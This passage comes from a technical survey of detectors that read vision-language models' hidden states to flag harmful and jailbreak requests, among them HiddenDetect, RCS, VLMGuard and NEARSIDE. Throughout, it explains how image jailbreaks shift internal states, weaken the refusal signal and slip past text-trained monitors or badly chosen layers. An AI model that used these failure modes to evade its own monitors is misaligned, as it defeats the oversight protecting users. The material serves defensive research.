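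A second experiment connects the shift to safety more directly. Liu and colleagues estimated the effect of an image by comparing the hidden state for the text alone, $h_t$, with the state for the same text and a meaningless image, $h_c$. They then corrected the state for the original input, $h_o$:

$$h^* = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c)$$

In the three-number example, a blank image that also moves the state by $\delta$ gives $h_t - h_c = -\delta$. Adding this difference with $\alpha = 1$ brings the score back to 0.65. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, correcting each request separately cut the rate of unsafe answers on VLSafe from 61.5% to 3.2%. Correcting all requests along one direction, estimated from a whole dataset, cut the rate to 5.4%. With the separate corrections, the model's score on a general visual question test fell slightly, from 79.2 to 77.3.

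The correction changed the model's behavior, but Liu and colleagues did not test a detector. Still, refusals could hardly have returned so completely if the image had erased the information about the harmful words. The image seems to have moved that information to where later parts of the model no longer responded to it.

A monitor could apply the same correction to its own copy of the hidden state without changing the model. For a linear probe, subtracting one average shift $\delta$ from every image request is the same as changing the threshold by $w \cdot \delta$. Correcting each request separately would require two more passes through the model, one with the text alone and one with a meaningless image. These extra passes would remove much of the computational advantage of activation monitors.

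All of this concerns harmful words accompanied by a picture. Xiao and colleagues' experiments suggest that the correction is less reliable when the picture supplies the harm. Among the defences they compared with their own was ShiftDC, which estimates how an image moves the hidden state relative to a text-only counterpart and removes the part of the shift that affects safety. They obtained these rates of unsafe answers for Qwen3-VL-8B:

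| Test | Source of the harm | No defence | With ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | Words drawn in the image | 28.6% | 22.8% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Picture with printed keywords | 43.1% | 47.7% |
| VLSBench | Picture | 34.1% | 35.1% |
| HoliSafe, both parts safe alone | Combination | 56.7% | 86.5% |

ShiftDC helped a little with drawn words but left the other results unchanged or made them worse. It did somewhat better on Gemma-3-12B, where unsafe answers on VLSBench fell from 69.4% to 65.1%. Xiao and colleagues had a competing method to promote, but the pattern makes sense, because if a request contains no harmful words, cancelling the general effect of an image leaves a state like that of a harmless text request.

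### The refusal signal is weaker and peaks in later layers

The shift also depends on the layer. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely the hidden state at the final input position matched refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", at each layer. It compared direct harmful requests with jailbreak versions of the same requests, both as text alone and with a generated image.

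Direct requests gave a strong refusal signal throughout the layers, with or without a matching picture. Jailbreaks gave a weaker signal that peaked in later layers, and latest when the jailbreak included a picture. Attacks with later peaks also tended to succeed more often. Jiang and colleagues attribute part of the delay to the extra processing needed to combine image and text. Indirect wording delayed the signal even without an image, so the picture is only part of the cause.

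A probe that reads one fixed layer can miss image jailbreaks if their signal peaks at a different layer from the signal for typed requests. In a hypothetical model, the signal peaks at layer 16 for typed requests and layer 24 for image jailbreaks. A developer who chose the layer using text data would pick 16 and read the image jailbreaks before their signal peaks. Changing the threshold might catch some of the missed jailbreaks, but moving the probe to layer 24 would require retraining it, because the same direction may not have the same meaning at another layer.

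Jiang and colleagues' own detector, which combines several layers, did worse on one image-based set but not on images in general. On LLaVA, its AUROC was 0.976 on the text-based FigTxt and 0.846 on its image-based counterpart, FigImg, but its highest score was 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench, which is also image-based. These scores don't measure transfer from text, because Jiang and colleagues chose the refusal words using harmful image-text prompts, expecting patterns from text alone to be insufficient.

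To isolate the effect of wording, Xiao and colleagues paired each of 300 generated pictures from MM-SafetyBench with two questions, one that named the harmful activity and one that referred neutrally to what the image showed. At a middle layer of Qwen3-VL-8B and of Gemma-3-12B, the two versions were close together along an axis for the content of the request but clearly apart along an axis for refusal. The models apparently represented a similar topic in both cases but had a much weaker tendency to refuse when the text was neutral. This is modest evidence that the models understood the two versions alike, because one axis captures little of a request's meaning.

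A possible reason is that models attend less to harmful content in images than in text. In the refused requests with harmful text, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention on text tokens. In the failed requests with an unsafe image, image tokens with a harmful meaning received 3.0% of the attention on image tokens. An image has hundreds of tokens, most of them background, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Attention could also differ between refused and failed requests for other reasons.

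To find the layers where refusal starts, Xu and colleagues looked for the first layer at which words like "sorry" gained more probability than any other word. In those layers, an image's average hidden state was much less similar to its caption's than CLIP's image and text vectors were to each other. Adding the caption's average hidden state to every image token raised refusals most when done in those layers. This shows that the refusal mechanism still works when it receives something text-like, but the caption's hidden state supplied the harmful meaning, so the result doesn't show that the image tokens already contained it in a usable form.

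Most of these measurements concern refusal, and a probe trained to detect harmfulness might work better. In the text models that Zhao, Huang and colleagues studied, activations a few tokens before the end of the prompt still indicated that wrongly accepted requests were harmful. If VLMs share this pattern, a probe could detect harmfulness even when the refusal signal at the final token is weak.

### Steering a model is different from detecting harm

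Several results that seem to show transfer come from steering, where researchers add a direction to the hidden states and see whether the behaviour changes. Xiao and colleagues computed, for each layer and several positions after the instruction,

$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful text}} - \mu_{\text{failed image-text}}$$

where the first term is the average hidden state of harmful-text requests that the model refused, and the second is the average for risky image-text requests that it answered. They added $v$ to the hidden states of the image-text requests and measured the change in the odds that the answer would start with a word of refusal. Many of these directions raised the odds substantially, especially in layers 19 to 30 of Qwen3-VL-8B and 20 to 48 of Gemma-3-12B.

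So a signal taken partly from text can trigger the model's refusal mechanism on image requests. The direction isn't purely text-derived, because the subtraction includes the failed image-text requests. A good steering direction may also be a poor detector. Steering depends on what the model does at $h + v$, whereas a monitor has to decide from $v \cdot h$. If a harmful and a harmless image request both have $v \cdot h = 0.1$, no threshold on that score separates them, yet adding $v$ might make the model refuse both. Xiao and colleagues found that their directions generally raised refusals of harmless visual questions too.

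At a few earlier layers, including layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 in Gemma-3-12B, the rise was much larger for risky requests than for harmless ones. The added vector was the same for every request, so the difference must come from the hidden states, which is indirect evidence that they already contain information separating the two sets. That information might be the risk itself, or it might only reflect that the harmless questions came from another benchmark with different kinds of pictures and questions.

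Xiao and colleagues then trained the direction from layers like these, keeping its effect on risky requests and reducing it on harmless ones. The trained direction cut unsafe answers on VLSBench from 34.1% to 1.5% in Qwen3-VL-8B. The training used 300 examples from VLSBench, so the improvement is evidence for the value of image data as well as for what text can supply. A direction trained on SIUO instead did nearly as well on VLSBench, with 3.2% unsafe answers.

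In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) searched for individual neurons that matter for safety in text, images and audio alike. A neuron here is one unit in the small network that processes each position separately. For each type of input, they ranked neurons by their contribution on 472 harmful requests and kept the top 3% in every layer. They discarded those that also ranked in the top 3% on harmless requests, then kept only the neurons that remained on all three lists.

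Switching off these shared neurons raised the average attack success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 29.1% to 45.2%, while switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 30.4%. Accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 48%. Tripling the shared neurons' activations cut the success rate of text-and-image attacks on one benchmark from 51.2% to 12.2%. It also reduced the success rate of attacks with video, although Yu and colleagues had used no video to find the neurons.

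This is good evidence that refusals of text and image requests depend on some of the same components. It is weaker evidence that a monitor trained on text would work on images, because Yu and colleagues used harmful images to select the neurons and measured only the model's answers. Some of the neurons may help produce a refusal after other parts of the model have recognised the harm. If so, a monitor that reads these neurons would miss the harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse.

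### A text threshold applied to image attacks

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing reuse directly, though its method, SafeProbing, uses output probabilities rather than hidden states. SafeProbing checks a model's answer while the model is still writing it. At randomly chosen points, it appends "Note that this is" and calculates the average negative log-probability of the continuation "illegal and unethical". A low score indicates harm. On text models, Zhao and colleagues used a threshold of 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token.

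They then calculated the same score for three unmodified VLMs under image attacks. They report averages and percentiles but no detection rates. The attack columns below give the score that 90% of cases stay under, and the last column gives the score that 90% of harmless cases exceed:

| Model | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | HADES | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.51 | 1.96 | 2.53 | 3.30 |
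| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.96 | 3.75 | 2.65 | 3.91 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 1.75 | 4.30 | 2.98 | 4.91 |

With the text threshold of 2.0, the check would miss more than 10% of attacks in six of the nine model-attack combinations. But on every model, all three attack figures are below the harmless one, so a threshold set separately for each VLM could catch at least 90% of each attack while flagging at most 10% of harmless cases. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that threshold would have to fall in the narrow gap between 3.75 and 3.91. A 10% false-positive rate is also far too high for most services. Even so, a higher threshold would catch many of the missed attacks without retraining.

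SafeProbing has an advantage over a monitor of the prompt because it runs after the model has turned the picture into words, so it only has to judge text. A text-trained probe might similarly transfer better to the hidden states of the answer than to those of an image prompt, but the model would have to write some harmful text first. Zhao and colleagues' results make this better transfer plausible, but they measured word probabilities rather than testing a probe.

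### Reuse, recalibrate or retrain

It is hard to justify using a text-trained monitor unchanged on images. Images shifted the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5 far enough to undo most of its refusals, and even a check that uses only the answer needed a different threshold for images. The shift may be smaller in newer models, especially if their developers included images in safety training, but they would have to measure it for each model.

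Recalibration is most likely to work when the harmful request is in words, whether typed or drawn in the image, and the picture adds little to their meaning. It also takes little work, because the threshold can be set using harmless requests with images. The monitor should keep a separate threshold for requests without images, because the image threshold of −0.15 in the three-number example would raise a false alarm on the harmless text request that scored −0.03.

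When the harm comes from the image, or only from the image and text together, it is safer to retrain the probe on examples with images and choose its layer and position again. Xiao and colleagues' results support this, since the refusal signal was weak for such requests and the most effective correction used image-text examples. The training set also needs harmless requests with images, or the probe could learn to treat any image as a sign of harm.

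None of these six studies trained a probe on text requests alone and then scored it on image requests, so it is uncertain how much performance a developer would lose by skipping the retraining. Such a test could present the same harmful aims as typed words, words drawn in an image and pictured objects, with matching harmless requests in each form. If AUROC stayed normal but recall was low at the text threshold, the developer would only need to recalibrate the threshold. If AUROC fell, but a probe trained on images at the same layer and position recovered it, the activations would contain the information and the text-trained weights would be at fault.

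## How do the monitors turn hidden states into a verdict?

The linear probe is one way to turn hidden states into a score. Jiang and colleagues' HiddenDetect instead measures how close the model is to refusing. Most competing detectors compare the request's hidden state with those of earlier examples. The choice of method affects how many examples a developer has to collect and which harmful requests the monitor can detect.

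### HiddenDetect: how close is the model to refusing?

A language model picks its next word by multiplying the last hidden state of its top layer by a matrix called the unembedding matrix. This gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. Hidden states from lower layers have the same size, so multiplying them by the same matrix shows roughly which words the model would predict at that depth. HiddenDetect does this for the final prompt token at each layer and looks for refusal words.

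Jiang and colleagues gave the model harmful image-text requests and collected the words that appeared often in its refusals. They then projected the final token's hidden state at every layer into the vocabulary and added any refusal-related words among the five highest-scoring. They repeated this until they found almost no new words. The published list has 20 entries. Some are typical of refusals ("sorry", "unfortunately"), others express alarm ("illegal", "deadly", "criminal"), and at least one, "Subject", is hard to explain.

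The refusal vector $r$ has one entry for each word in the vocabulary, 1 for the words on the list and 0 for all others. If $z_l$ holds the word scores at layer $l$, the strength of refusal at that layer is the cosine

$$F_l = \frac{z_l \cdot r}{\lVert z_l \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

For an invented vocabulary of five words ("sorry", "illegal", "sure", "the" and "dish"), $r = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0)$. A request with the word scores $(2, 2, 1, 0, 0)$ has a cosine similarity to $r$ of $4 / (3 \times \sqrt{2}) = 0.94$. A request with the scores $(0, 1, 2, 2, 0)$ has a similarity of $1 / (3 \times \sqrt{2}) = 0.24$.

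HiddenDetect doesn't use every layer. To choose among them, Jiang and colleagues ran six unsafe and six safe prompts through the model, four of each with an image and two without. They averaged $F_l$ within each group and subtracted:

$$F'_l = \bar F_l^{\,\text{unsafe}} - \bar F_l^{\,\text{safe}}$$

The chosen range runs from the lowest to the highest layer where this difference exceeds its value at the final layer. In a six-layer model with differences of 0.00, 0.01, 0.05, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.03, the range would be layers three to five. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, which has 32 layers, the rule selected layers 16 to 29. The final layer is a usable baseline because the difference tends to rise in the middle of the model and shrink again towards the end.

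For a new request, HiddenDetect adds up $F_l$ over the chosen range of layers with the trapezoidal rule, which counts the two end layers at half weight. For example, three layers with the values 0.10, 0.14 and 0.12 give 0.05 + 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.25. The method has no weights to train and needs only a word list, a range of layers and a threshold.

Jiang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on three open models and four sets of prompts. XSTest is a text set that mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones written to provoke needless refusals. FigTxt and FigImg hold typed and drawn versions of FigStep attacks. The harmless side of the two image tests came from MM-Vet, a collection of ordinary questions about pictures. These are the AUROC figures:

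| Model | XSTest | FigTxt | FigImg | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.997 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.823 | 0.991 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.764 | 0.910 |

HiddenDetect beat every other detector in their comparison, but its scores on Qwen-VL were lower throughout. This is a risk for a monitor that relies on the model's refusal signal, because models differ in how strongly their safety training ties harm to refusal words. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *VLMGuard*, found a similar gap when they tested HiddenDetect on other data. Its AUROC ranged from 0.865 to 0.903 on LLaVA-1.6-7B and from 0.703 to 0.833 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They were promoting a competing detector, but had no obvious reason to favour one model over the other.

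Much of the performance depends on the layers. Jiang and colleagues repeated three of the tests with different sets of layers, this time with a plain sum and with MM-Vet as the harmless side throughout:

| Layers in the sum | FigTxt | FigImg | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the chosen range | 0.630 | 0.502 | 0.750 |
| All | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.960 |
| Chosen range only | 0.925 | 0.830 | 0.977 |

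Without the chosen layers, HiddenDetect did no better than guessing on requests drawn in the image. Adding the other layers to the chosen ones lowered its score by 0.19 on the same test but by less than 0.02 on MM-SafetyBench. So a developer who picked the layers carelessly might notice no problem on one benchmark and lose most of the signal on another.

The twelve prompts that set the range of layers therefore matter a lot. One of the unsafe prompts shows an empty numbered list for the model to complete, as FigStep does, and two show a picture with a phrase printed below it, as in MM-SafetyBench. Jiang and colleagues describe the method as free of training, which is fair in that it doesn't train any weights. But attacks in the style of the tests had already informed the choice of layers, and an unfamiliar attack might produce its strongest signal in other layers.

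### RCS: distance to harmless and harmful examples

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) presents a method called RCS. It stores labelled examples of harmless and harmful requests and checks which group a new request is closer to, rather than looking for refusal.

RCS first chooses a layer. It uses SGXSTest, a text dataset of paired prompts, one safe and one harmful, with nearly the same wording. The pairing matters because any difference between the two groups' hidden states should then come from the harm and not from the topic or the style. At each layer, RCS combines three measures of how well the final-token states separate:

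- the width of the gap that a linear classifier (a support vector machine, or SVM) can leave between the groups;
- the silhouette score, which is high when each state is much closer to its own group than to the other;
- the distance between the two group averages, divided by the average spread within the groups.

As an example of the last one, suppose the averages lie 6 units apart, and the states lie on average 2 units from their centre in one group and 4 in the other. The mean spread is 3, so the ratio is 6 / 3 = 2. At another layer, the averages might lie 12 units apart with spreads of 10 and 14. The ratio there is only 1 because the groups overlap more, even though their averages are further apart. The three highest-ranked layers were 14 to 16 on LLaVA-1.6-7B and 20 to 22 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

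Distance measurements are unreliable when each state has some 4,000 numbers and there are only about 2,000 training examples, because estimates of spread become unstable. Many of the numbers also have nothing to do with safety. RCS therefore trains a small network to compress each state to 256 numbers. Training pulls together examples from the same dataset, pushes different datasets apart, and pushes the centre of all harmful examples away from the centre of all harmless ones. Separating harmful from harmless examples gets about five times the weight of the dataset clustering.

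The network is rewarded for telling datasets apart, and harmful and harmless examples usually come from different datasets, so it may learn to detect the dataset rather than the harm. The network is also large for the amount of data. KCD, one of the two versions of RCS, had a false-positive rate on LLaVA with a standard deviation of about six percentage points over 20 runs with different random seeds.

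The two versions differ in how they measure distance. MCD (Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection) describes each training dataset by its average $\mu$ and its covariance $\Sigma$, a table of how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance from a compressed state $z$ to a dataset is

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)}$$

This counts a deviation as large if the dataset rarely varies in that direction. A state 3 units from the average is far away where the standard deviation is 1 and quite ordinary where it is 5. MCD takes the distance to the nearest harmless dataset and subtracts the distance to the nearest harmful one:

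$$s_{\text{MCD}} = \min_{\text{harmless}} D(z) - \min_{\text{harmful}} D(z)$$

KCD (K-nearest Contrastive Detection) makes no assumption about the shape of the groups. It scales every state to length 1, finds the $k$-th nearest harmless example and the $k$-th nearest harmful one, and subtracts the two distances:

$$s_{\text{KCD}} = \lVert z - z_{(k)}^{\text{harmless}} \rVert - \lVert z - z_{(k)}^{\text{harmful}} \rVert$$

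RCS uses $k = 50$, so that a few odd or mislabelled examples don't decide the score.

This example uses KCD in two dimensions with $k = 2$. States of length 1 lie on a circle, so an angle describes each one, and two states separated by an angle $\theta$ are $2\sin(\theta/2)$ apart. Three harmless examples are at 0°, 10° and 20°, and three harmful ones are at 90°, 100° and 110°. There are two new requests, A at 80° and B at −60°.

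| | Distance to 2nd nearest harmless example | Distance to 2nd nearest harmful example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (80°) | 1.15 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| B (−60°) | 1.15 | 1.97 | −0.82 |

With a threshold of 0, A triggers the alarm and B passes. Both are equally far from the harmless examples, so a one-class detector, which learns only from harmless inputs, would give them the same score and flag both or neither. B could be a harmless request of an unfamiliar kind, such as a medical scan sent to a monitor whose harmless examples are all holiday photographs. In that case, the subtraction prevents a false alarm.

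It doesn't keep every unfamiliar request from triggering the alarm. A request at 200° is far from all the examples, lying 1.99 from the second nearest harmless one and 1.53 from the second nearest harmful one. It scores 0.46 and triggers the alarm, although the only evidence against it is that it is slightly closer to the harmful examples than to the harmless ones.

### Why the subtraction approximates a likelihood ratio

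The best score for a state $z$ is the likelihood ratio, $p(z \mid \text{harmful}) / p(z \mid \text{harmless})$, which compares how often harmful and harmless requests produce that state. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score detects more harmful requests at the same false-positive rate. We don't know these probabilities, but we can estimate them from distances to examples.

Suppose each group follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and both have the same covariance. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

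$$\log \frac{p(z \mid \text{harmful})}{p(z \mid \text{harmless})} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{\text{harmless}}^2 - D_{\text{harmful}}^2\right)$$

MCD subtracts the distances without squaring them. This doesn't change the sign, because the difference of the squares equals the difference of the distances times their sum, which is positive. It can change the order of the scores, though. Distances of 3 and 1 give an MCD score of 2 and a log ratio of 4, while distances of 10 and 8.5 give a lower MCD score, 1.5, but a much higher log ratio, 13.9. MCD therefore gives less extreme scores than the log ratio to requests that are far from both groups. That is probably sensible, because a Gaussian fitted to a few hundred examples is unreliable that far from the data. MCD also lets the covariances differ, which adds a term to the exact log ratio, but MCD omits that term.

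For KCD, the argument goes through density. If the $k$-th nearest of $N$ examples is at distance $R$, then $k$ examples fit into a ball of that radius. In $d$ dimensions the volume of the ball grows as $R^d$, so the density near $z$ is roughly proportional to $k / (N R^d)$. Dividing the harmful density by the harmless one and taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{p(z \mid \text{harmful})}{p(z \mid \text{harmless})} \approx d \log \frac{R_{\text{harmless}}}{R_{\text{harmful}}} + \log \frac{N_{\text{harmless}}}{N_{\text{harmful}}}$$

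When both groups have the same number of examples, the last term is zero, and the ratio favours "harmful" exactly when the KCD score, $R_{\text{harmless}} - R_{\text{harmful}}$, is positive.

The approximation therefore holds for the decision at a threshold of 0 and is looser at any other threshold. The likelihood ratio is also optimal only for requests that come from the same distributions as the training examples. An attack unlike anything in the training set still gets a score, but the lemma's guarantee does not cover it.

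### Other ways to get a score

LoD, a detector by Liang and colleagues, reduces each layer's hidden state to a single probability, using a linear classifier trained for that layer on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe requests. The unsafe requests were plainly worded, came with matching generated pictures, and included no jailbreaks. LoD discards layers whose classifiers fall below a set accuracy and combines the remaining probabilities into a short profile of the request. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, is trained on the profiles of 320 safe requests. LoD flags a request when the autoencoder reconstructs its profile poorly. LoD's contribution is to apply one-class detection to safety information alone, so an unusual picture shouldn't matter unless it also changes the per-layer probabilities. Jailbreaks produced profiles between those of safe and plainly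 unsafe requests, so they seem to lower the model's internal estimate of harm without bringing it down to normal.

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, read individual attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that collect information from other positions. They fitted a small probe to every head, using as few as one harmful and one harmless example. With plenty of training data, over half the heads could separate the two groups, but with one or two pairs, only a few still exceeded 80% accuracy. They called these few "safety heads". A logistic regression, trained on a larger labelled set, then gives the verdict from these heads' combined outputs at the last position. When the detector flags a request, the system adds a warning to the prompt and lets the model answer instead of blocking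 the request. On MM-SafetyBench, this cut attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 87.2% to 3.6%, while the share of harmless requests that passed fell from 94.9% to 90.0%.

Their experiments also show that a monitor's accuracy depends on where it reads. Averaging hidden states over all input tokens instead of using the last token's lowered accuracy on MM-SafetyBench from 95.4% to 67.1%. A detector on the vision encoder reached 94.0% on MM-SafetyBench, where only the images differ between harmful and harmless items, but exactly 50% on VLGuard, where the harm can also depend on the text.

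JDJN, from Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From "Sure" to "Sorry"*, starts from jailbreaks that worked. For each layer, it learns a mask $m$ with one value between 0 and 1 for every entry of the hidden state, and multiplies the layer's output by $1 - m$. Training minimises

$$\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 + \text{loss}(\text{refusal})$$

The loss is small when the model starts its answer with a word like "Sorry", and the other term keeps the mask small. Gan and colleagues call the entries with high mask values JailNeurons. JDJN has to turn these entries down to make the model refuse. They are entries of a layer's output, unlike the neurons that Yu and colleagues studied. An SVM then classifies requests by these entries, taken from every third or fifth layer. JDJN needs a few hundred labelled examples, including successful attacks on the same model, and access to gradients while it learns the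 masks. But it captures how attacks get past the refusal mechanism, which can't be learned from plainly harmful requests alone.

VLMGuard is meant for a service that has plenty of traffic and few labels. Fang and colleagues took unlabelled requests, of which 0.5% were harmful in the main experiments, and found the directions $v_j$ along which the final-token states vary most. Each request gets the score

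$$\kappa_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j \left( (f_i - \mu) \cdot v_j \right)^2$$

where $f_i$ is its state, $\mu$ the average over all requests and $\lambda_j$ a weight that is larger for directions with more variation. Requests above a threshold become provisional "harmful" examples, the rest become "harmless" ones, and a small network learns to tell them apart. The network is there because the raw score also reacts to style. Paraphrasing harmless requests raised their scores noticeably, and the trained network was much less affected. Its average AUROC was 0.930 on LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.948 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Fang and colleagues also tested a 72-billion-parameter model, a rare size in this literature, and there one of the three tests improved from 0.920 to 0.975.

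VLMGuard's results are more convincing than its explanation for them. VLMGuard argues that harmful requests are rare and lie far from the average, so the directions of greatest variation point towards them. But if a share $\pi$ of the requests is harmful and the two group averages are $\Delta$ apart, the gap adds only $\pi(1 - \pi)\Delta^2$ to the variance. At $\pi$ = 0.5% that is about $\Delta^2/200$, so the gap would have to be about 14 times the spread of the harmless requests along their own most variable direction to set the leading direction by itself. Yet VLMGuard reached an AUROC of 0.88 with a single harmful request in the unlabelled data, and it remained stable when 90% of the data was harmful. More likely, harmful requests lie along directions in which harmless ones already vary a lot, at least at some layers. Fang and colleagues also chose the layer, $k$ and the threshold with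 100 labelled examples, which may contribute more to the results than their small number suggests.

*Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents NEARSIDE, which detects only images with altered pixels. It works like the difference-of-means version of the refusal direction. Each of its 500 training pairs contains the same query with an original and an altered picture. The "attacking direction" is the average difference between their final-token states at the last layer, and the threshold is halfway between the two groups' average scores along that direction. Huang and colleagues kept only pairs where the altered picture drew a harmful answer and the original didn't. Many of the queries come from collections of harmful prompts, so a harmful question with an unaltered picture counts as benign. NEARSIDE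 can therefore complement a monitor for harmful requests but can't replace one.

NEARSIDE's accuracy averaged 83.1% on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4. However, a fixed threshold can miss many altered images. In the weakest test on LLaVA, NEARSIDE caught only 43.0% of them. Moving the threshold raised this to 87.6%, but Huang and colleagues found the better value by looking at the test scores, which an operator couldn't do.

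### The methods side by side

All seven methods need access to the model's internals, so only the model's developer or someone running an open model can use them.

| Method | Signal | Position | Layers | Training data | Access beyond hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to refusal words | Final prompt token | A range, 16–29 in LLaVA-1.6-7B | Harmful prompts for the word list, 6 safe and 6 unsafe prompts for the layers | Unembedding matrix |
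| RCS (MCD, KCD) | Distance to harmless minus distance to harmful examples | Final prompt token | One, chosen by separability | About 2,000 labelled requests, including jailbreaks | None |
| LoD | Unusual profile of per-layer harm probabilities | One vector per layer | All with accurate classifiers | 100 safe–unsafe pairs, 320 safe requests, no jailbreaks | None |
| Safety heads | Outputs of selected attention heads | Final prompt token | Wherever the best heads are | 1 or 2 pairs to find the heads, more labelled requests for the classifier | Separate output of each head |
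| JDJN | Entries that keep a jailbroken model from refusing | One vector per layer | Every third or fifth | A few hundred labelled requests, including successful jailbreaks | Gradients, during training |
| VLMGuard | Position along directions of high variation, then a classifier | Final prompt token | One, usually in the middle | Unlabelled traffic, 100 labelled requests for settings | None |
| NEARSIDE | Position along one attacking direction | Final prompt token | Last | 500 pairs of original and altered images | None |

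### No layer suits every monitor

HiddenDetect and RCS both use LLaVA-1.6-7B, but HiddenDetect reads layers 16 to 29 and RCS works best on layers 14 to 16, so they have only layer 16 in common. This is probably because they rely on different signals. Word scores only become meaningful in the upper half of the model, once it has started to prepare its answer, whereas a classifier can use a difference between the groups before that difference has any connection to words. The classifiers in LoD exceeded 90% accuracy as early as the fourth layer, although separating plainly harmful requests from ordinary questions is an easy task.

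Summing over layers helps only if the layers are comparable. HiddenDetect benefits from summing over its chosen range of layers. But when Fang and colleagues summed VLMGuard's score over the layers instead of using the best layer, AUROC on one test fell from 0.920 to 0.815.

There may not be a best layer even for one model and one type of classifier. Gan and colleagues trained SVMs on single layers of four models, using one type of attack at a time, and tested them on other attacks and other harmless requests. On Janus-Pro-7B, nearly every layer was close to 100% accurate on the type of data it was trained on, but every layer fell below 80% on at least one other dataset. A developer could not have predicted this from validation scores, because they were about the same for nearly all the layers. This is a good reason to read several layers, as JDJN and LoD do, and to choose them using data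 that includes more than one kind of attack.

RCS chooses its layers with text pairs, although the refusal signal tends to peak in later layers for image jailbreaks than for typed requests. RCS still found good layers for its own tests, perhaps because separability depends less on where the refusal signal peaks.

### What a refusal-based monitor must miss

HiddenDetect's score rises only when the hidden state moves towards the words on its list, so there is little for any threshold to detect if the model never treats a request as something to refuse. Qwen3-VL-8B, for instance, recognised the pistol in the user's photograph and still gave the tips. A classifier trained on labelled examples could learn that a firearm together with such a question is harmful, even if the model shows no sign of refusing. HiddenDetect would catch the request only if the picture had moved the hidden state towards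 the listed words. That is possible, though not guaranteed, because the list includes words like "deadly" and "illegal", and a model can represent danger internally and still answer.

A refusal-based monitor will therefore look better on a test set that includes many failed attacks than on one where every attack worked. Gan and colleagues tested HiddenDetect only on attacks that had succeeded. With the false-positive rate held to at most 5%, it detected 33.5% of JailBreakV attacks, 55.2% of FigStep attacks and 34.0% of a pixel-based attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B. On Janus-Pro, the figures were 41.5%, 62.4% and 61.1%. These numbers come from a competitor, and recall at 5% false positives always looks worse than an AUROC. Still, the results are consistent with a refusal-based monitor being weakest where the model's own defences are weakest.

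A trained classifier can still have the same problem as the word list. The unsafe examples for LoD were plainly harmful requests of the kind these models usually refuse. In such data, "harmful" and "about to be refused" are nearly the same label, so the classifiers may have learned either one. Training on harmful requests that the model answered, as JDJN does, separates the two labels. Adding harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses would also separate them. A refusal-based monitor is likely to flag these harmless requests. HiddenDetect's comparatively low scores on XSTest, 0.868 on LLaVA and 0.762 on Qwen-VL, may partly reflect such false alarms, because the safe prompts in that set are meant to provoke them.

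A refusal-based monitor also depends on which requests the developer trained the model to refuse. Suppose a pharmacy runs an open model and wants to block questions about doses for children, which the model answers readily. HiddenDetect would have no refusal to measure, so lowering its threshold would not help. With a few hundred labelled examples, the pharmacy could instead train a probe or an RCS detector to detect these questions, provided that the hidden states distinguish them from the ones it wants to answer.

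## Do high benchmark scores show that a monitor recognises harm?

Many of the AUROC figures for these monitors come from tests in which researchers take harmful requests from one dataset and harmless requests from another, then measure how well the monitor separates them. Jiang and colleagues, for example, tested how well HiddenDetect separates FigStep attacks from ordinary questions in MM-Vet. But two datasets differ in many ways besides harm. One may contain photographs and the other generated pictures, or one may have longer questions.

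Suppose every harmful picture in a test contains printed words and no harmless picture does. A detector of printed words would reach an AUROC of 1.0 on that test without any information about harm. Its test scores would not distinguish it from a monitor that recognises harmful requests. In use, however, it would flag a photograph of a shop sign and pass a photograph of a weapon.

### Near-perfect scores without a single harmful example

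A trial in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, the paper that introduced RCS, shows that a detector may score highly without being given any harmful examples. The detector scored each new request by its Mahalanobis distance from LLaVA's layer-16 hidden states for 414 harmless questions from MM-Vet v2. It used neither the trained compression nor the subtraction that define RCS. The test set combined the remaining fifth of MM-Vet v2 with attacks from three collections.

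The researchers then repeated the trial with FLAVA, a separate model that turns images and text into general-purpose vectors, called embeddings, and plays no part in answering the request. They compared both versions with existing detectors, including JailDAM, which learns from harmless examples only and uses CLIP's vectors. These are the AUROC figures:

| Detector | Source of the signal | All attacks | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV |
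|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | LLaVA | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Mahalanobis distance | FLAVA | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| JailDAM | CLIP | 0.955 | 0.913 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
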